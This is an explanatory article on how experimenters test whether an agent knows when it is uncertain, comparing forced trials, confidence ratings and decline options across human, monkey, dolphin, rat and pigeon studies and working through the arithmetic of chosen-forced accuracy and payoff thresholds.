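# Testing whether an agent knows when it is uncertain: forced trials, confidence ratings and decline options compared

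## What a test of uncertainty monitoring measures

Uncertainty monitoring is the ability to tell which of one's own answers are likely to be wrong. Psychologists treat it as part of metacognition, the monitoring and control of one's own thinking. They have tested for it in people, apes, monkeys, dolphins, rats and pigeons, and researchers now run similar tests on language models.

Every test of uncertainty monitoring combines a main task with a monitoring judgement. The main task is a question or discrimination that the experimenter can mark right or wrong, such as naming a capital city or saying which of two tones is higher. In the monitoring judgement, the agent shows how likely it thinks its answer is to be right, by giving a rating, placing a bet or declining to answer. The research literature calls the main task "type 1" and the monitoring judgement "type 2". The experimenter scores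 the main task against the facts and the monitoring judgement against the agent's own successes and failures on the main task. A player who gets most of a quiz wrong can therefore still monitor perfectly if they know which of their answers are right.

People's skill at a task and their ability to tell when they have made an error can vary separately. *The neural basis of metacognitive ability* (Fleming and Dolan, 2012) describes an experiment by Song and colleagues in which people judged either the orientation or the contrast of a visual pattern and then rated their confidence. Skill at one judgement did not predict skill at the other, but people whose confidence tracked their errors well on one task tended to show the same ability on the other.

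### One quiz, three designs

A quizmaster can run a general-knowledge quiz in three ways. The first is to require an answer to every question, which makes each question a forced trial. The resulting score doesn't measure uncertainty monitoring. The second is to require every answer but also ask players to rate their confidence in each one, for example as a percentage. The third is to let players skip a question without penalty, which is a decline option.

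In *Monitoring and Control Processes in the Strategic Regulation of Memory Accuracy*, Koriat and Goldsmith (1996) gave 71 students at the University of Haifa 60 questions, such as the name of the first emperor of Rome. The students first had to answer every question, guessing if necessary, and rate their confidence in each answer. They then took the same test again, but could skip questions. Each right answer earned one shekel, while each wrong answer lost one shekel for some students and ten for others.

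Students who wrote their own answers (others chose from a list of five) got 46.7% right when they had to answer every question. When they could skip questions, 76.4% of the answers they gave were right under the mild penalty and 88.1% under the harsh one. Only about 1% of answers changed between passes, so the improvement came from leaving answers out. Some of the omitted answers were correct, so right answers fell to about 38% of all 60 questions.

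An accuracy of 88% on the answers a player chooses to give therefore depends on how much the player knows, how well the player can tell good answers from bad ones, and how sure the player must be before answering. Much of the difficulty in designing these tests is in separating these three factors.

### Monitoring and control

Nelson and Narens (1990), in *Metamemory*, supplied the vocabulary that most later work uses. They divide thinking into an object level, which does the remembering or perceiving, and a meta level, which holds a model of what the object level is doing. Monitoring is the flow of information from the object level to the meta level, and control is the flow in the other direction, which starts, continues or stops an action. They compare control to speaking into a telephone handset, which gives the speaker no information about the other end, so control needs a logically separate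 monitoring component.

Koriat and Goldsmith turned this into a simple rule for the quiz. The player finds the best available answer and estimates the probability that it is right. The player gives the answer if that probability reaches a threshold and otherwise withholds it. The best threshold depends on the payoffs. If a right answer earns one shekel and a wrong one costs one, the player gains on average by answering whenever the probability *p* is above one half. If a wrong answer costs ten, *p* must be greater than 10(1 − *p*), which means above 10/11, or about 0.91.

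The students moved their thresholds in the right direction. From the questions each student answered and skipped, the experimenters estimated an average threshold of 0.61 under the mild penalty and 0.84 under the harsh one. The method yields upper bounds, so the students may only appear too cautious under the mild penalty. A single threshold per student accounted for 92% of the decisions to answer or skip, which is a good fit for such a simple model.

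In a second experiment, Koriat and Goldsmith disrupted students' monitoring but not their control by including 30 "deceptive" questions among 90. These were questions like "What is the capital of Australia?", which many people confidently answer with Sydney. The students' average confidence was about the same on ordinary questions (31%) and deceptive ones (32%), but they got 28% of the ordinary questions right and only 12% of the deceptive ones. The rank correlation between confidence and correctness also fell from 0.90 to 0.26, so confidence nearly stopped distinguishing right answers from wrong ones. Yet the students still used their confidence to decide what to skip, with about the same threshold as before.

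The player was acting sensibly on a bad signal, but an observer who saw only the selective skipping might have taken it for self-knowledge. An agent may also have a good signal of its likely errors and fail to act on it, perhaps because it has never learned what the decline option does, or because it dislikes the outcome of declining. Goldsmith and Koriat (2003), in *Dolphins on the witness stand*, complained that research on animals had not yet dealt well enough with the distinction between having a good signal and acting on it. This matters because in many animal experiments the decline response is the only evidence of either.

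### Right or wrong, confident or unconfident

In this invented example, a player answers 100 compulsory questions, gets 60 right, and marks each answer "confident" or "unconfident". The results fit into a table with four cells. *How to measure metacognition* (Fleming and Lau, 2014) starts from the same table. The names of the cells come from signal detection theory, the mathematics of telling a signal from noise.

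| | Confident | Unconfident |
|---|---|---|
| Right | 48 (type 2 hit) | 12 (type 2 miss) |
| Wrong | 10 (type 2 false alarm) | 30 (type 2 correct rejection) |

Monitoring sensitivity is how well the monitoring judgement separates right answers from wrong ones. This player is confident about 80% of the right answers and 25% of the wrong ones, so the marks give some information about which answers are right. If the two percentages were equal, the marks would give none, however confident the player was overall.

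The two marks may cover more than two levels of confidence. Suppose the player has strong confidence in 32 answers, of which 30 are right; middling confidence in 26, of which 18 are right; and weak confidence in the other 42, of which 12 are right. The table counts both strong and middling confidence as "confident". A stricter player with identical feelings might count only strong confidence. The top row would then become 30 and 30, and the bottom row 2 and 38. The two players differ only in their threshold, the level of confidence below which an agent declines or gives a low rating.

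If allowed to skip questions, the first player would answer 58 and get 83% of them right, while the stricter player would answer 32 and get 94% right. The two players have exactly the same insight into which answers are wrong, but the stricter player seems to have more when judged on accuracy alone.

Calibration is how closely stated confidence matches the share of answers that are right at that confidence. A weather forecaster is well calibrated if it rains on about 60% of the days with a 60% forecast. The quiz player would be well calibrated if they wrote 95%, 70% and 30% for the three shades of feeling, since their answers are right 94%, 69% and 29% of the time.

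In this version of the quiz, a right answer earns one point, a wrong answer loses one, and a skipped question scores zero. The results below are for four players who would each get 60 of the 100 questions right if they had to answer all of them.

| Player | Stated confidence | Answers if | Right | Wrong | Points |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sound | 95%, 70% or 30% | above 50% | 48 | 10 | 38 |
| Overconfident | 99%, 95% or 85% | above 50% | 60 | 40 | 20 |
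| Flat | always 60% | above 50% | 60 | 40 | 20 |
| Too strict | 95%, 70% or 30% | above 90% | 30 | 2 | 28 |

The overconfident player sorts right answers from wrong ones as well as the sound player does, and loses 18 points only because it is badly calibrated. The flat player is perfectly calibrated but has no monitoring sensitivity. The strict player has good sensitivity and good calibration, but loses 10 points because its threshold is wrong for these payoffs.

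If the quiz recorded only which questions people skipped, the overconfident and flat players would be indistinguishable, since each answers everything and gets 60 right. Confidence ratings distinguish them. Anyone who knows the overconfident player's habits can relabel 85% as 30% and use the ratings, but the flat player rates every answer 60%, so no relabeling can show which answers are more likely to be right.

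Confidence ratings can separate right answers from wrong ones perfectly and still be very poorly calibrated. Koriat and Goldsmith imagine a person who assigns a probability of 41% to every right answer and 40% to every wrong one. In Fleming and Lau's example, a person rates every right answer at 90% and every error at 80%, but gets only 60% right.

The designs also differ in how much of the four-cell table they fill. Forced trials with confidence ratings fill all four cells. With a decline option, the "unconfident" column usually can't be split into right and wrong because, as Fleming and Dolan point out, an agent that opts out has not done the task, so there is no performance to score.

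### Where the designs came from

Confidence ratings date back to the beginnings of experimental psychology in America. The philosopher Charles Sanders Peirce and the psychologist Joseph Jastrow served as their own subjects in an experiment on the sense of pressure, which they presented in 1884. Their paper, *On Small Differences in Sensation* (1885), describes a modified post-office scale that pressed on a fingertip. The subject had to say whether the pressure had risen and then fallen or fallen and then risen, and to rate his confidence from 0 (no preference for either answer) to 3 (as sure as one could be about such things).

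In 1,125 trials, Peirce was wrong on 3% of the answers he gave a confidence mark of 3, 10% of those he marked 2, 18% of those he marked 1 and 38% of those he marked 0. His confidence therefore tracked his errors. But when Jastrow moved on to smaller differences in weight, he stopped using the marks 2 and 3, although the experimenters reported that his judgement had become more accurate. His lower marks reflected a change in his threshold for a high mark rather than a loss of skill.

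Animals cannot use such a scale as it stands. A University at Buffalo press release, *New Research Finds Some Animals Know Their Cognitive Limits* (2003), attributed the slow start of animal research to the difficulty of asking a creature without language whether it has doubts. The decline option avoided this difficulty. *The Cognitive Architecture of Uncertainty* (Smith, Jackson and Church, 2019) describes its first use, in 1995, with a bottlenose dolphin named Natua, who classified tones as high or low and could use a third response to avoid a trial. Similar experiments with rhesus monkeys followed in 1997 and 1998.

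Crystal (2019) traces the next step to a 2001 study of monkeys by the psychologist Robert Hampton. Hampton argued that an animal that can tell when it has forgotten something should be more accurate when it may decline memory tests than when it must take them all. Other experimenters later let monkeys stake tokens on answers they had just given, as a substitute for verbal ratings. In their review, *Metacognition in nonhuman primates*, Subias, Katsu and Yamada (2024) report a consensus that great apes and some macaques monitor some of their own cognitive processes, but they describe the question as still open for capuchin monkeys.

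### Hampton's four criteria

With so many species and procedures in play, the field needed a standard for what counts as a test of metacognition at all. Hampton, in *Multiple demonstrations of metacognition in nonhumans* (2009), set out four criteria, all of them about behaviour that an outsider can observe:

1. There is a primary behaviour that the experimenter can score for accuracy or efficiency.
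2. That accuracy or efficiency varies.
3. There is a secondary behaviour from which the experimenter can infer monitoring or regulation of the thinking behind the primary one.
4. The experimenter explicitly tests whether the two behaviours correlate.

In the quiz, the primary behaviour is answering and the secondary one is rating or skipping. Variation is the easiest criterion to overlook. If a quiz is so easy that a player gets everything right, the bottom row of the four-cell table is empty, and more data won't show whether the player could have spotted an error. To test the correlation, Hampton recommends that experimenters control what the subject knows where they can, for instance by asking about material they never taught. They then know independently which questions the subject should skip.

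The criteria deliberately leave open how the agent meets them. Hampton contrasts two questions. If a colleague asks whether you remember the title of B. F. Skinner's first book, you have to search your memory, and nobody else can do that for you. If a friend asks whether you could answer a six-year-old's question about psychology, you can say yes based on your general expertise, and the friend could have guessed the same. A quiz player who skips every opera question because they have always done badly on them would satisfy all four criteria without relying on any internal sign of doubt.

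Evidence that an agent uses an internal sign of uncertainty would not settle whether it consciously feels uncertain. Subias and colleagues cite the psychologist Josef Perner's distinction between being in a state and knowing that one is in it; an animal may respond adaptively to its own uncertainty without being aware of it. People's verbal reports don't settle the question either. Nelson and Narens treat introspective reports as data that a theory has to explain, distortions included, and don't assume that they are accurate.

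Monitoring sensitivity and conscious experience can each occur without the other. Fleming and Lau give the example of people who vividly hallucinate a target. They would be confident but wrong, so they would score badly on monitoring even though their experience was real. Some patients with blindsight, who can respond to things they report not seeing, have hunches good enough to give better-than-chance monitoring without any visual experience.

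Natua hesitated and waggled his head on the hardest tones. Smith and colleagues think critics have been too quick to explain such behaviour away. They consider it possible that he was in conscious turmoil over the decision, but they do not assert it.

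## Forced trials and what they reveal about declined questions

An agent that declines a question leaves no answer to mark. A quiz player who skips 40 questions at random leaves as many blanks as one who skips the 40 they know least about. To tell the two players apart, the experimenter needs to know what each would have scored on the whole quiz, and can find out by removing the decline option on some trials.

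In a 1999 study of pigeons, the psychologists Alastair Inman and Sara Shettleworth argued that an animal without metacognition should be equally accurate whether or not it can decline a test. An animal with metacognition should be less accurate on forced trials, because these include some tests it would have declined (Crystal and Foote, *Metacognition in Animals*, 2009). The standard that grew out of the 1999 study also requires the animal to decline more often, and the gap in accuracy to widen, as the tests get harder.

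### How the procedure works

Robert Hampton's 2001 experiment with rhesus monkeys became the model for later ones. Crystal (2019), in *Comparative Approaches to Metacognition*, calls it the field's gold standard. Each day the monkeys got a new set of four clip-art images. On each trial, a monkey saw one image on a touchscreen and, after a delay, had to pick it out from all four.

At the end of the delay, before the four images appeared, the monkey could touch one icon to take the memory test or another to decline it on two thirds of trials. On the remaining third, only the icon for taking the test appeared. A right answer earned a peanut and a wrong answer earned nothing. Declining always earned a food pellet, which the monkeys liked less than a peanut.

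Forced trials are chosen at random, so forced and choice trials contain on average the same mix of well-remembered and forgotten images. The monkey can't tell which kind of trial it is on until the delay is over. If it knew earlier, it might try less hard to remember the image on trials where it could decline the test, and its memory would then differ between the two kinds of trial.

Inman and Shettleworth also insisted that the animal choose before it sees the test. The monkey then has to decide from what it remembers and can't react to the four images. This makes the judgement harder. Hampton (2019) reports that declining improves monkeys' accuracy more when they can already see the test than when they must decide beforehand.

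The main result is the chosen-forced difference, which is accuracy on the choice trials that the agent answered minus accuracy on forced trials.

### Estimating accuracy on the declined questions

Because the assignment is random, forced trials are a fair sample of what would have happened on the choice trials. Suppose an agent declines a share *q* of its choice trials and gets a share *C* of the others right. About the same share *q* of the forced trials will be ones that it would have declined if it could. It gets these right at some unknown rate *D*, and the rest at rate *C*. Its accuracy on all forced trials, *F*, is therefore a mixture of the two:

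*F* = (1 − *q*)*C* + *qD*

The experimenter can measure everything in this equation except *D*, and can rearrange it to find *D*:

*D* = (*F* − (1 − *q*)*C*) / *q*

The quiz player in the four-cell table got 60 of 100 questions right when they had to answer everything. If allowed to skip, the same player would answer 58 questions and get 48 right. So *F* is 0.60, *q* is 0.42 and *C* is 48/58, or about 0.83. The questions the player would have answered contribute 0.58 × 0.83 = 0.48 to the forced score. The remaining 0.12 comes from the 42% the player would have skipped, so *D* is 0.12/0.42, or about 0.29. The table gives the same figure, since 12 of the player's 42 unconfident answers were right.

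An experimenter can therefore fill in the missing column of the table without collecting confidence ratings. The result is only an average, so it doesn't show which skipped questions the player would have got right.

The same equation can be rearranged to show what the chosen-forced difference consists of:

*C* − *F* = *q*(*C* − *D*)

The difference depends on how often the agent declines and on how much better it does on the questions it accepts than on those it declines. The table below shows this for four quiz players who would each get 60% right if they had to answer everything. The first two are the original player and the stricter one, who answers only when very sure.

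| Player | Skips (*q*) | Right when answering by choice (*C*) | Chosen-forced difference (*C* − *F*) | Would get right among skipped (*D*) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 42% | 83% | 23 points | 29% |
| Stricter | 68% | 94% | 34 points | 44% |
| Skips at random | 42% | 60% | 0 | 60% |
| Never skips | 0% | 60% | 0 | no estimate |

The stricter player has a much larger chosen-forced difference than the original player, although both have the same insight into their errors. Comparing *C* with *D* is fairer and gives similar gaps of about 50 and 54 points. A difference of zero is also ambiguous, because it can come from the player who skips at random and has no useful insight, or from the player who never skips, who may have excellent insight but see no reason to act on it.

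Guessing also limits how large the difference can be. With four options, an agent that knows nothing still gets about 25% right, so *D* shouldn't fall much below 0.25 unless something is misleading the agent. An estimate of *D* well below the guessing rate, or below zero, is a sign that something has gone wrong.

All of this rests on the assumption that taking away the decline option doesn't itself change how well the agent performs.

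### Monkeys and pigeons

Before introducing the decline option, Hampton lengthened the delay until the monkeys' accuracy was between chance and perfect, so that they would remember on some tests and forget on others. Once they could decline, they were more accurate on the tests they chose than on the tests they had to take. He then varied the delay from 12.5 to 200 seconds. Crystal and Foote reproduce the results of one monkey, which declined more often after longer delays and also showed a larger accuracy gap between chosen and forced tests.

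Hampton also ran trials on which the monkey saw no image before the delay. The experimenter doesn't need the mixture formula to know *D* on these trials, because a monkey with nothing to remember can only guess. Hampton reports that the monkeys overwhelmingly declined these tests, and according to *Play It Again* (Foote, 2010), they did so more often than on normal trials from the first session. This is stronger evidence than the chosen-forced difference alone, since the monkeys had no chance to learn from experience that such trials went badly. Subias and colleagues cite several later experiments in which monkeys again declined more often after long delays or when they had nothing to remember.

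The method was developed with pigeons, but they did less well. In Inman and Shettleworth's first experiment, the decline option appeared at the same time as the memory test. They also tried a stricter version, in which the birds had to choose before seeing the test. Crystal says the study suggests that pigeons may show signs of metacognition, but adds that a 2008 study by Sutton and Shettleworth cast doubt on this. Hampton concludes that neither study found metacognitive performance when the choice came first.

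### Rats that could decline, and rats that rarely did

In 2007, Allison Foote and Jonathon Crystal adapted Hampton's design for eight rats. A rat heard a burst of noise lasting 2 to 8 seconds and had to classify it as short (up to 3.62 seconds) or long (4.42 seconds or more) by pressing one of two levers. Before the levers appeared, the rat poked its nose into one lit hole to take the test or another to decline it. On a third of trials, only the hole for taking the test was lit. A right answer earned six pellets, a wrong answer earned none, and declining earned three.

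The published pattern, which resembled the monkeys', came from only three of the eight rats. These three declined most often when the noise's length was close to the boundary between short and long, and their accuracy fell more steeply with difficulty on forced tests than on chosen ones. The other five took 97.8% of the tests on average, and Foote and Crystal concluded that these rats had not learned what the holes did and provided no evidence either way.

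*Metacognition in the Rat*, a critical blog post named after the original paper, gives another reason. A rat that presses a lever at random earns three pellets on average, the same as it gets for declining, so it never gains anything by declining.

The three remaining rats declined about 15%, 45% and 70% of the hardest tests, according to figures the blogger read off the paper's charts. The blogger was baffled that even a rat that rarely declined these tests got about 75% right when it could decline, but just under 50% when it couldn't.

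The mixture formula shows that selective declining cannot fully explain this result. For the rat that declined 15% of tests, the tests it accepted should contribute 0.85 × 0.75 = 0.64 to its forced accuracy. It should therefore have scored about 71% on forced tests if it guessed on those it would have declined, and 64% if it got all of those wrong. Its actual score of 50% would require *D* to be −0.92, which is impossible. If the rat guessed, selective declining accounts for only about 4 points of the 25-point gap. Unless the chart readings are badly off, the rest came from chance variation or from some effect of the forced trials themselves.

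The blog post suggests that the rats had learned to decline noises of medium length, and pressed a lever at random when they couldn't. Avoiding certain stimuli can produce a difference between chosen and forced trials without any self-monitoring, but it doesn't explain these numbers. This rat treated only 15% of the hardest noises as ones to avoid, so pressing at random on those would have lowered its accuracy on forced trials by the same 4 points.

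### Forcing the other choice as well

In a later experiment with eight rats, Foote replaced the option to decline with an option to hear the noise again. On some trials the rat had to take the test at once, on others it had to hear the noise again before the test, and on the rest it could choose. Every trial now ended in an answer, so the experimenter could score the rat whichever option it took.

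Foote reasoned that a rat will tend to choose a repeat when it is doing badly, whereas forced repeats come whether it is doing well or badly. On difficult noises, rats should therefore be more accurate after a forced repeat than after a chosen one, and she found that they were. In her thesis, she took this as evidence of metacognition in rats. But in a later account, quoted in *Metacognition in the Rat*, she and Crystal wrote that other parts of the data did not fit, and that the mixed pattern did not support metacognition in rats.

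Shoko Yuki and Kazuo Okanoya also forced both responses in a 2017 experiment. *The Utility of Internal Cognitive States as Discriminative Cues Affecting Behavioral Adaptation* (Yuki, Sakurai and Okanoya, 2019) describes and extends that experiment. The rats had to remember a location and return to it after a delay. On choice trials, they could take this memory test or escape to an easier task that needed no memory but gave a smaller reward. Other trials offered only the test or only the easier task. Having one option therefore doesn't always mean that a memory test is coming, and a rat keeps experiencing both outcomes whichever one it prefers.

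One group of rats chose among six locations and the other between two. The rats with six locations were more accurate on chosen tests than on forced ones, but none of the four rats with two locations showed this difference. Yuki and colleagues think that rats attend to the state of their memory only when it benefits them. A rat with two options is right half the time by guessing and may get enough rewards without the extra effort.

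The size of the effect also depends on the guessing rate. Suppose a rat declines 20% of tests, on which it would only have guessed, and gets 90% of the rest right. With two options, its chosen-forced difference will be 0.2 × (0.90 − 0.50), or 8 points. With six options, it will be about 15 points. The same self-knowledge is therefore harder to detect in the two-choice task, especially with only four rats.

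A follow-up suggests that this isn't the whole explanation. Yuki and colleagues moved two rats that had succeeded with six locations to the two-location task, and analysed 30 sessions of 90 trials from each. Both rats were still significantly more accurate on the tests they chose, so the two-location task can reveal the difference in a rat that has already learned to use its memory in this way. The experimenters acknowledge that these rats may instead have carried over some external cue from the first task.

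People don't always show the effect either. Yuki and colleagues gave 42 adults a memory test for sounds and had them place a high-risk or low-risk bet just before each answer. On some trials the computer forced the bet. The researchers told participants to maximise their score but didn't mention using their confidence. On average, people were no more accurate when they chose the high-risk bet than when the computer forced it, though individuals ranged from 31 points worse to 37 points better.

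Participants with poorer accuracy on forced trials tended to gain more from choosing (a correlation of −0.36), which Yuki and colleagues take as a sign that people rely on their confidence when they need it. Some of this correlation is probably an artefact, because someone who does badly on forced trials by chance will also have a larger apparent gain. The result should still caution anyone testing animals, since few people would conclude from it that adults can't tell when they have forgotten something.

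### When forcing changes the answer

An agent may perform worse on forced trials because it is frustrated or surprised that the decline option is missing. In some experiments, an animal that answers wrongly gets a timeout as well as no food, so one that has forgotten the image will probably be penalized and cannot avoid it by declining. If it then responds carelessly, *F* will be too low and the animal will appear to know more about its own errors than it does.

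The formula magnifies such effects because it divides any error in *F* by *q*. If forcing lowered the quiz player's accuracy by 5 points, the estimate of *D* would fall by 12 points, from 29% to 17%. For an agent that declines a tenth of its trials, the same drop in accuracy would lower the estimate by 50 points.

Having a choice may also improve performance. *Drinking the waters of Lethe*, a review of choice in research on forgetting, describes a "self-choice effect", in which people remember material better when they chose to learn it than when someone assigned it to them. This effect can't explain Hampton's results, because his monkeys had already studied the image when they learned whether they had a choice, but it would be a serious problem in a test that let people choose their questions before studying the answers. According to the review, people also respond more slowly when they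 choose freely between responses than when the task dictates one, although the general pattern of responses is similar.

An experimenter can check for these effects with questions so easy that the agent almost never declines them. When *q* is close to zero, *C* and *F* should be nearly equal, so any sizeable gap must come from forcing or from chance. According to the blog post's interpretation of the charts, Foote and Crystal's rats almost never got the easiest noises wrong on forced tests. The missing decline option is therefore unlikely to have confused them about the levers, though it might still have disturbed them on harder noises.

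Another check is to run some blocks of trials with no decline option, so that the agent has no reason to expect one, and compare accuracy there with accuracy on forced trials. These blocks should alternate with ordinary ones, because otherwise practice could explain any difference.

### How many trials to force

Hampton forced a third of trials, as did Foote and Crystal.

One reason to have more choice trials than forced trials is that the agent doesn't answer every choice trial. If the original quiz player faced 300 questions and had to answer 100, they would answer about 116 of the other 200 and skip 84. The two accuracy figures would then be based on similar numbers of answers. For an agent that rarely declines, an even split would also give similar numbers.

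Forcing only a tenth of the questions would leave 30 forced answers. With so few answers, a true accuracy of 60% could easily come out as 50% or 70%, which would put *D* anywhere from 5% to 52%. A missing decline option is also routine when a third of all trials are forced, but when forced trials are rare it is more surprising and so more likely to disturb the agent.

A forced trial provides no information about when the agent declines, so forcing too many leaves less data on that question. It also gives an animal fewer chances to learn what the decline option does. Comparing several levels of difficulty leaves fewer trials at each level. If 100 forced trials were split equally among Hampton's five delays, each delay would have only 20.

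The number of forced trials matters little if the agent accepts every question, as five of the eight rats nearly did, or declines every question, which leaves no chosen answers to compare. Experimenters therefore adjust the task until the agent accepts some questions and declines others, for example by changing the memory delay or the amount of work required after declining.

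## Decline options and the price of not answering

An agent that may decline a question has to compare what it would gain on average by answering with what it would get for certain by declining. The experimenter sets the payoffs for both, so the number of questions an agent declines means little unless we know those payoffs.

### How the payoff sets the threshold

Suppose a right answer earns 1 point, a wrong answer loses *c* points and declining earns *v* points. If the agent's answer has a probability *p* of being right, answering earns on average

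*p* − (1 − *p*)*c*

This is more than *v* whenever

*p* > (*v* + *c*) / (1 + *c*)

The right-hand side is the threshold for an agent that maximizes its points. If a right answer earns something other than 1, the experimenter first divides all the payoffs by that amount. For Foote and Crystal's rats, declining earned half as much as a right answer and there was no food penalty for errors, so *v* was 0.5, *c* was 0 and the threshold was one half.

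The table applies three payoff schemes to the quiz player from the four-cell table. The player has strong confidence in 32 answers (94% right), middling confidence in 26 (69% right) and weak confidence in 42 (29% right).

| Right / wrong / declined | Threshold | Questions answered | Right among those answered | Points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| +1 / 0 / 0 | 0 | 100 | 60% | 60 |
| +1 / −2 / 0 | 2/3 | 58 | 83% | 28 |
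| +1 / −2 / +½ | 5/6 | 32 | 94% | 60 |

Under the first scheme, a blank scores no higher than an error, so even a player with perfect insight should never decline. The penalty in the second scheme makes declining better than giving a weak answer, and the half point in the third makes it better than giving a middling one too.

The threshold also has to be higher than the chance of guessing right, or declining never earns more on average than answering. The rats' threshold was no higher than that chance. Any task with two options has the same problem if a correct answer earns +1, a wrong answer −1 and declining 0.

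An agent loses very few points if its threshold is slightly off. Under the second scheme, the player's 26 middling answers gain 18 points and lose 16, so skipping them all would lower the total only from 28 to 26. A wrong decision about whether to answer a question lowers the expected score by (1 + *c*) times the distance between *p* and the threshold. An agent therefore has little reason to find the exact threshold, and an experimenter shouldn't read much into a small departure from it.

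Animal experiments often penalize errors with a timeout rather than lost points. If an animal earns a pellet every 10 seconds on average, it misses about two pellets during a 20-second timeout. If declining is about as quick as answering, this is equivalent to the +1, −2, 0 scheme, with a threshold of two thirds. As the animal improves and earns pellets faster, it misses more of them during the same timeout, so the best threshold rises even though the experimenter has changed nothing.

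### The dolphin's tones and the monkeys' pixels

In the 1995 experiment with the bottlenose dolphin Natua, J. David Smith and colleagues used one "high" tone of 2,100 Hz and a range of "low" tones from 1,200 to 2,099 Hz. A right answer earned a reward and a wrong one led to a timeout. The third response cancelled the trial and moved Natua on to an easier one, so declining took some time but avoided the risk of a timeout.

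The dolphin had little trouble with tones far below 2,100 Hz. He mostly declined trials with tones just below 2,100 Hz, where he could hardly tell low from high. People doing the same task declined sparingly, and in the same part of the range. Ferrigno et al. (2019) note that many macaques have since passed tests of this type.

Smith's group adapted the design to vision in 1997 with the sparse-dense task, which they gave to rhesus monkeys and people. Subjects saw a box of lit pixels on a screen and had to answer "dense" if it contained exactly 2,950 of them and "sparse" if it contained fewer. Errors again led to a timeout, which subjects could avoid by declining. Both species declined most often around the density at which they were about equally likely to answer "sparse" or "dense".

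According to *Uncertainty Monitoring by Young Children in a Computerized Task*, monkeys show the same pattern when they judge brightness, line length or circle size. They do worst near the boundary between the two categories, and they decline there too.

Subias and colleagues describe a sparse-dense experiment in which capuchin monkeys, by contrast, rarely declined when right answers earned food and declining earned nothing. By the formula, that is the correct policy when errors carry no penalty. But the capuchins still rarely declined after the experimenters introduced penalties, which is harder to explain as a sensible policy. The same animals readily learned to use a rewarded response for boxes of intermediate density, so they could tell which boxes were near the middle.

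### When to offer the option

An experimenter can offer the decline option before the question, alongside the possible answers, or after the stimulus has gone. The timing determines what information the agent can use to decide whether to decline.

An agent that must decide whether to decline before it sees the question knows at most what kind of question is coming. Declining can therefore show that it knows some of its own weaknesses, but not that it doubts its answer to that particular question. Capuchins may have this general knowledge. Subias and colleagues report that capuchins given a choice of tasks picked the one they were better at, but were not significantly more accurate than when they had no choice.

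In the sparse-dense task, the decline option appears alongside the two answers while the box is still on the screen. This arrangement is the simplest to teach, and it shows whether the agent avoids the trials it tends to get wrong. It does not show whether the agent is responding to its own doubt or to the look of the box, because the agent could learn to decline at a certain pixel density just as it learns to answer "sparse" or "dense" at others.

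Hampton's memory test removed the stimulus before offering monkeys the option to decline, so they could not use the visible stimulus as a cue. They could still have used other cues, such as the length of the delay. This arrangement also makes a failure harder to interpret, because the animal may have been unable to keep track of the task.

Ferrigno et al. describe separating the confidence choice from the main task as an attempt to bring out a more reflective kind of uncertainty. The separation can go further if the agent judges an answer it has already given. The agent then bets on that answer or rates its confidence in it, and can no longer use the judgement to avoid the question.

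### Caution, a taste for risk and weak monitoring

An agent declines a question when its confidence falls below its threshold. Its decline rate therefore depends on two unknowns, its confidence across the questions and its threshold, and a change in either can produce any rate.

With payoffs of +1, −2 and 0, the original quiz player declines 42 questions. A player who minds losing twice as much as the points warrant treats a loss of 2 as a loss of 4, so their threshold is 4/5 and they decline 68. A player who treats the same loss as a quarter of a point has a threshold of 1/5 and declines none. All three are equally able to tell their right answers from their wrong ones. The flat player from the first quiz, who gives every answer a 60% chance of being right, now declines all 100 questions.

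In Koriat and Goldsmith's first experiment, students who wrote their own answers volunteered 27.5 of the 60 on average, and those who chose from a list of five volunteered 30.2, a difference that could easily be chance. Yet the two groups differed in almost everything that affects that number. The students with the list were surer of their answers (67% against 50% on average), but they also demanded more confidence before answering (a threshold of about 0.80 against 0.66), and these two differences roughly cancelled out. They were also worse at telling their right answers from their wrong ones.

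Attitudes to risk are a particular worry with animals. Heilbronner and Hayden (2013), in *Contextual Factors Explain Risk-Seeking Preferences in Rhesus Monkeys*, report that macaques strongly prefer a risky reward to a safe one of similar average value. They suspect this preference comes from the design of the gambling tasks, in which the stakes are very small, the gambles come in quick succession, and the monkey learns the odds by experience. Most decline experiments share these features.

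The preference can also reverse. In *Macaques are risk-averse in a freely moving foraging task*, Eisenreich, Hayden and Zimmermann (2019) let macaques move between four feeding stations in a large enclosure. The monkeys stayed longer at stations where the food ran down predictably than at those where it ran down at random, but this preference also reversed when food was more plentiful. A monkey's attitude to risk in one task is a poor predictor of its attitude in another, so experimenters who want to allow for it have to measure it in the decline task itself.

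Risk tolerance may explain part of the difference between capuchins and macaques. An agent that guesses between two answers is still right half the time, which may be enough for an animal that tolerates risk. *What are my chances* describes a task designed to make guessing less attractive. Monkeys had to find the largest of six shapes and could opt out of any trial. Every rhesus monkey, including some that had never used a decline option before, selectively avoided the hardest trials. Most of the capuchins now opted out sometimes, but less often than the macaques. The capuchins' earlier reluctance to opt out was therefore at least partly due to the odds of guessing correctly. The remaining difference could come from either risk tolerance or the ability to monitor uncertainty.

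Experimenters can measure an agent's attitude to risk by including trials on which it can only guess. In *Great Apes' Risk-Taking Strategies in a Decision Making Task*, apes chose between a safe reward and a risky one hidden under one of several cups. They saw which cup it was under on only some trials. When they hadn't seen it, they found the reward 47% of the time with two cups, 31% with three and 24% with four, about as often as they would by guessing. Their choices on these trials show how willing they are to gamble at known odds, and an experimenter can compare them with their choices when they have some relevant knowledge.

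The apes took the safe reward more often when they hadn't seen the other reward being hidden, when the safe reward was larger, and when there were more cups, which made a correct guess less likely.

### Changing the price

If the payoffs set the threshold, an experimenter can change the payoffs to move it and see how accuracy varies with coverage (the share of questions answered). The quiz player's results under the second and third payoff schemes are two points on one curve. A player who is only more cautious will be elsewhere on that curve, while a player with better insight will be on a higher one. The curve is flat for someone who skips at random, because skipping more questions doesn't change their expected accuracy on the rest.

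Koriat and Goldsmith worked out the shape of the curve for an idealised person whose confidence is perfectly calibrated and spread evenly from 0 to 100%. If confidence can take any value in that range, a threshold of *t* gives

accuracy of the answers given = (1 + *t*)/2

right answers as a share of all questions = (1 − *t*²)/2

With no threshold, accuracy on answered questions and the share of all questions answered correctly are both 50%. Raising *t* to 0.5 lifts accuracy to 75% but lowers the share answered correctly to 37.5%. Raising it to 0.9 lifts accuracy to 95% but lowers that share to 9.5%. The first 25-point gain in accuracy comes with a 12.5-point drop in the share answered correctly, and the next 20-point gain comes with a 28-point drop.

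People show the same pattern. In experiments that Koriat and Goldsmith published in 1994, the option to skip raised accuracy by 19 points under a mild penalty, while right answers fell by only 3 points. A harsher rule, under which a single wrong answer wiped out all of a person's winnings, raised accuracy by another 15 points and lowered right answers by 13 points. A quarter of the people under the harsher rule made no errors.

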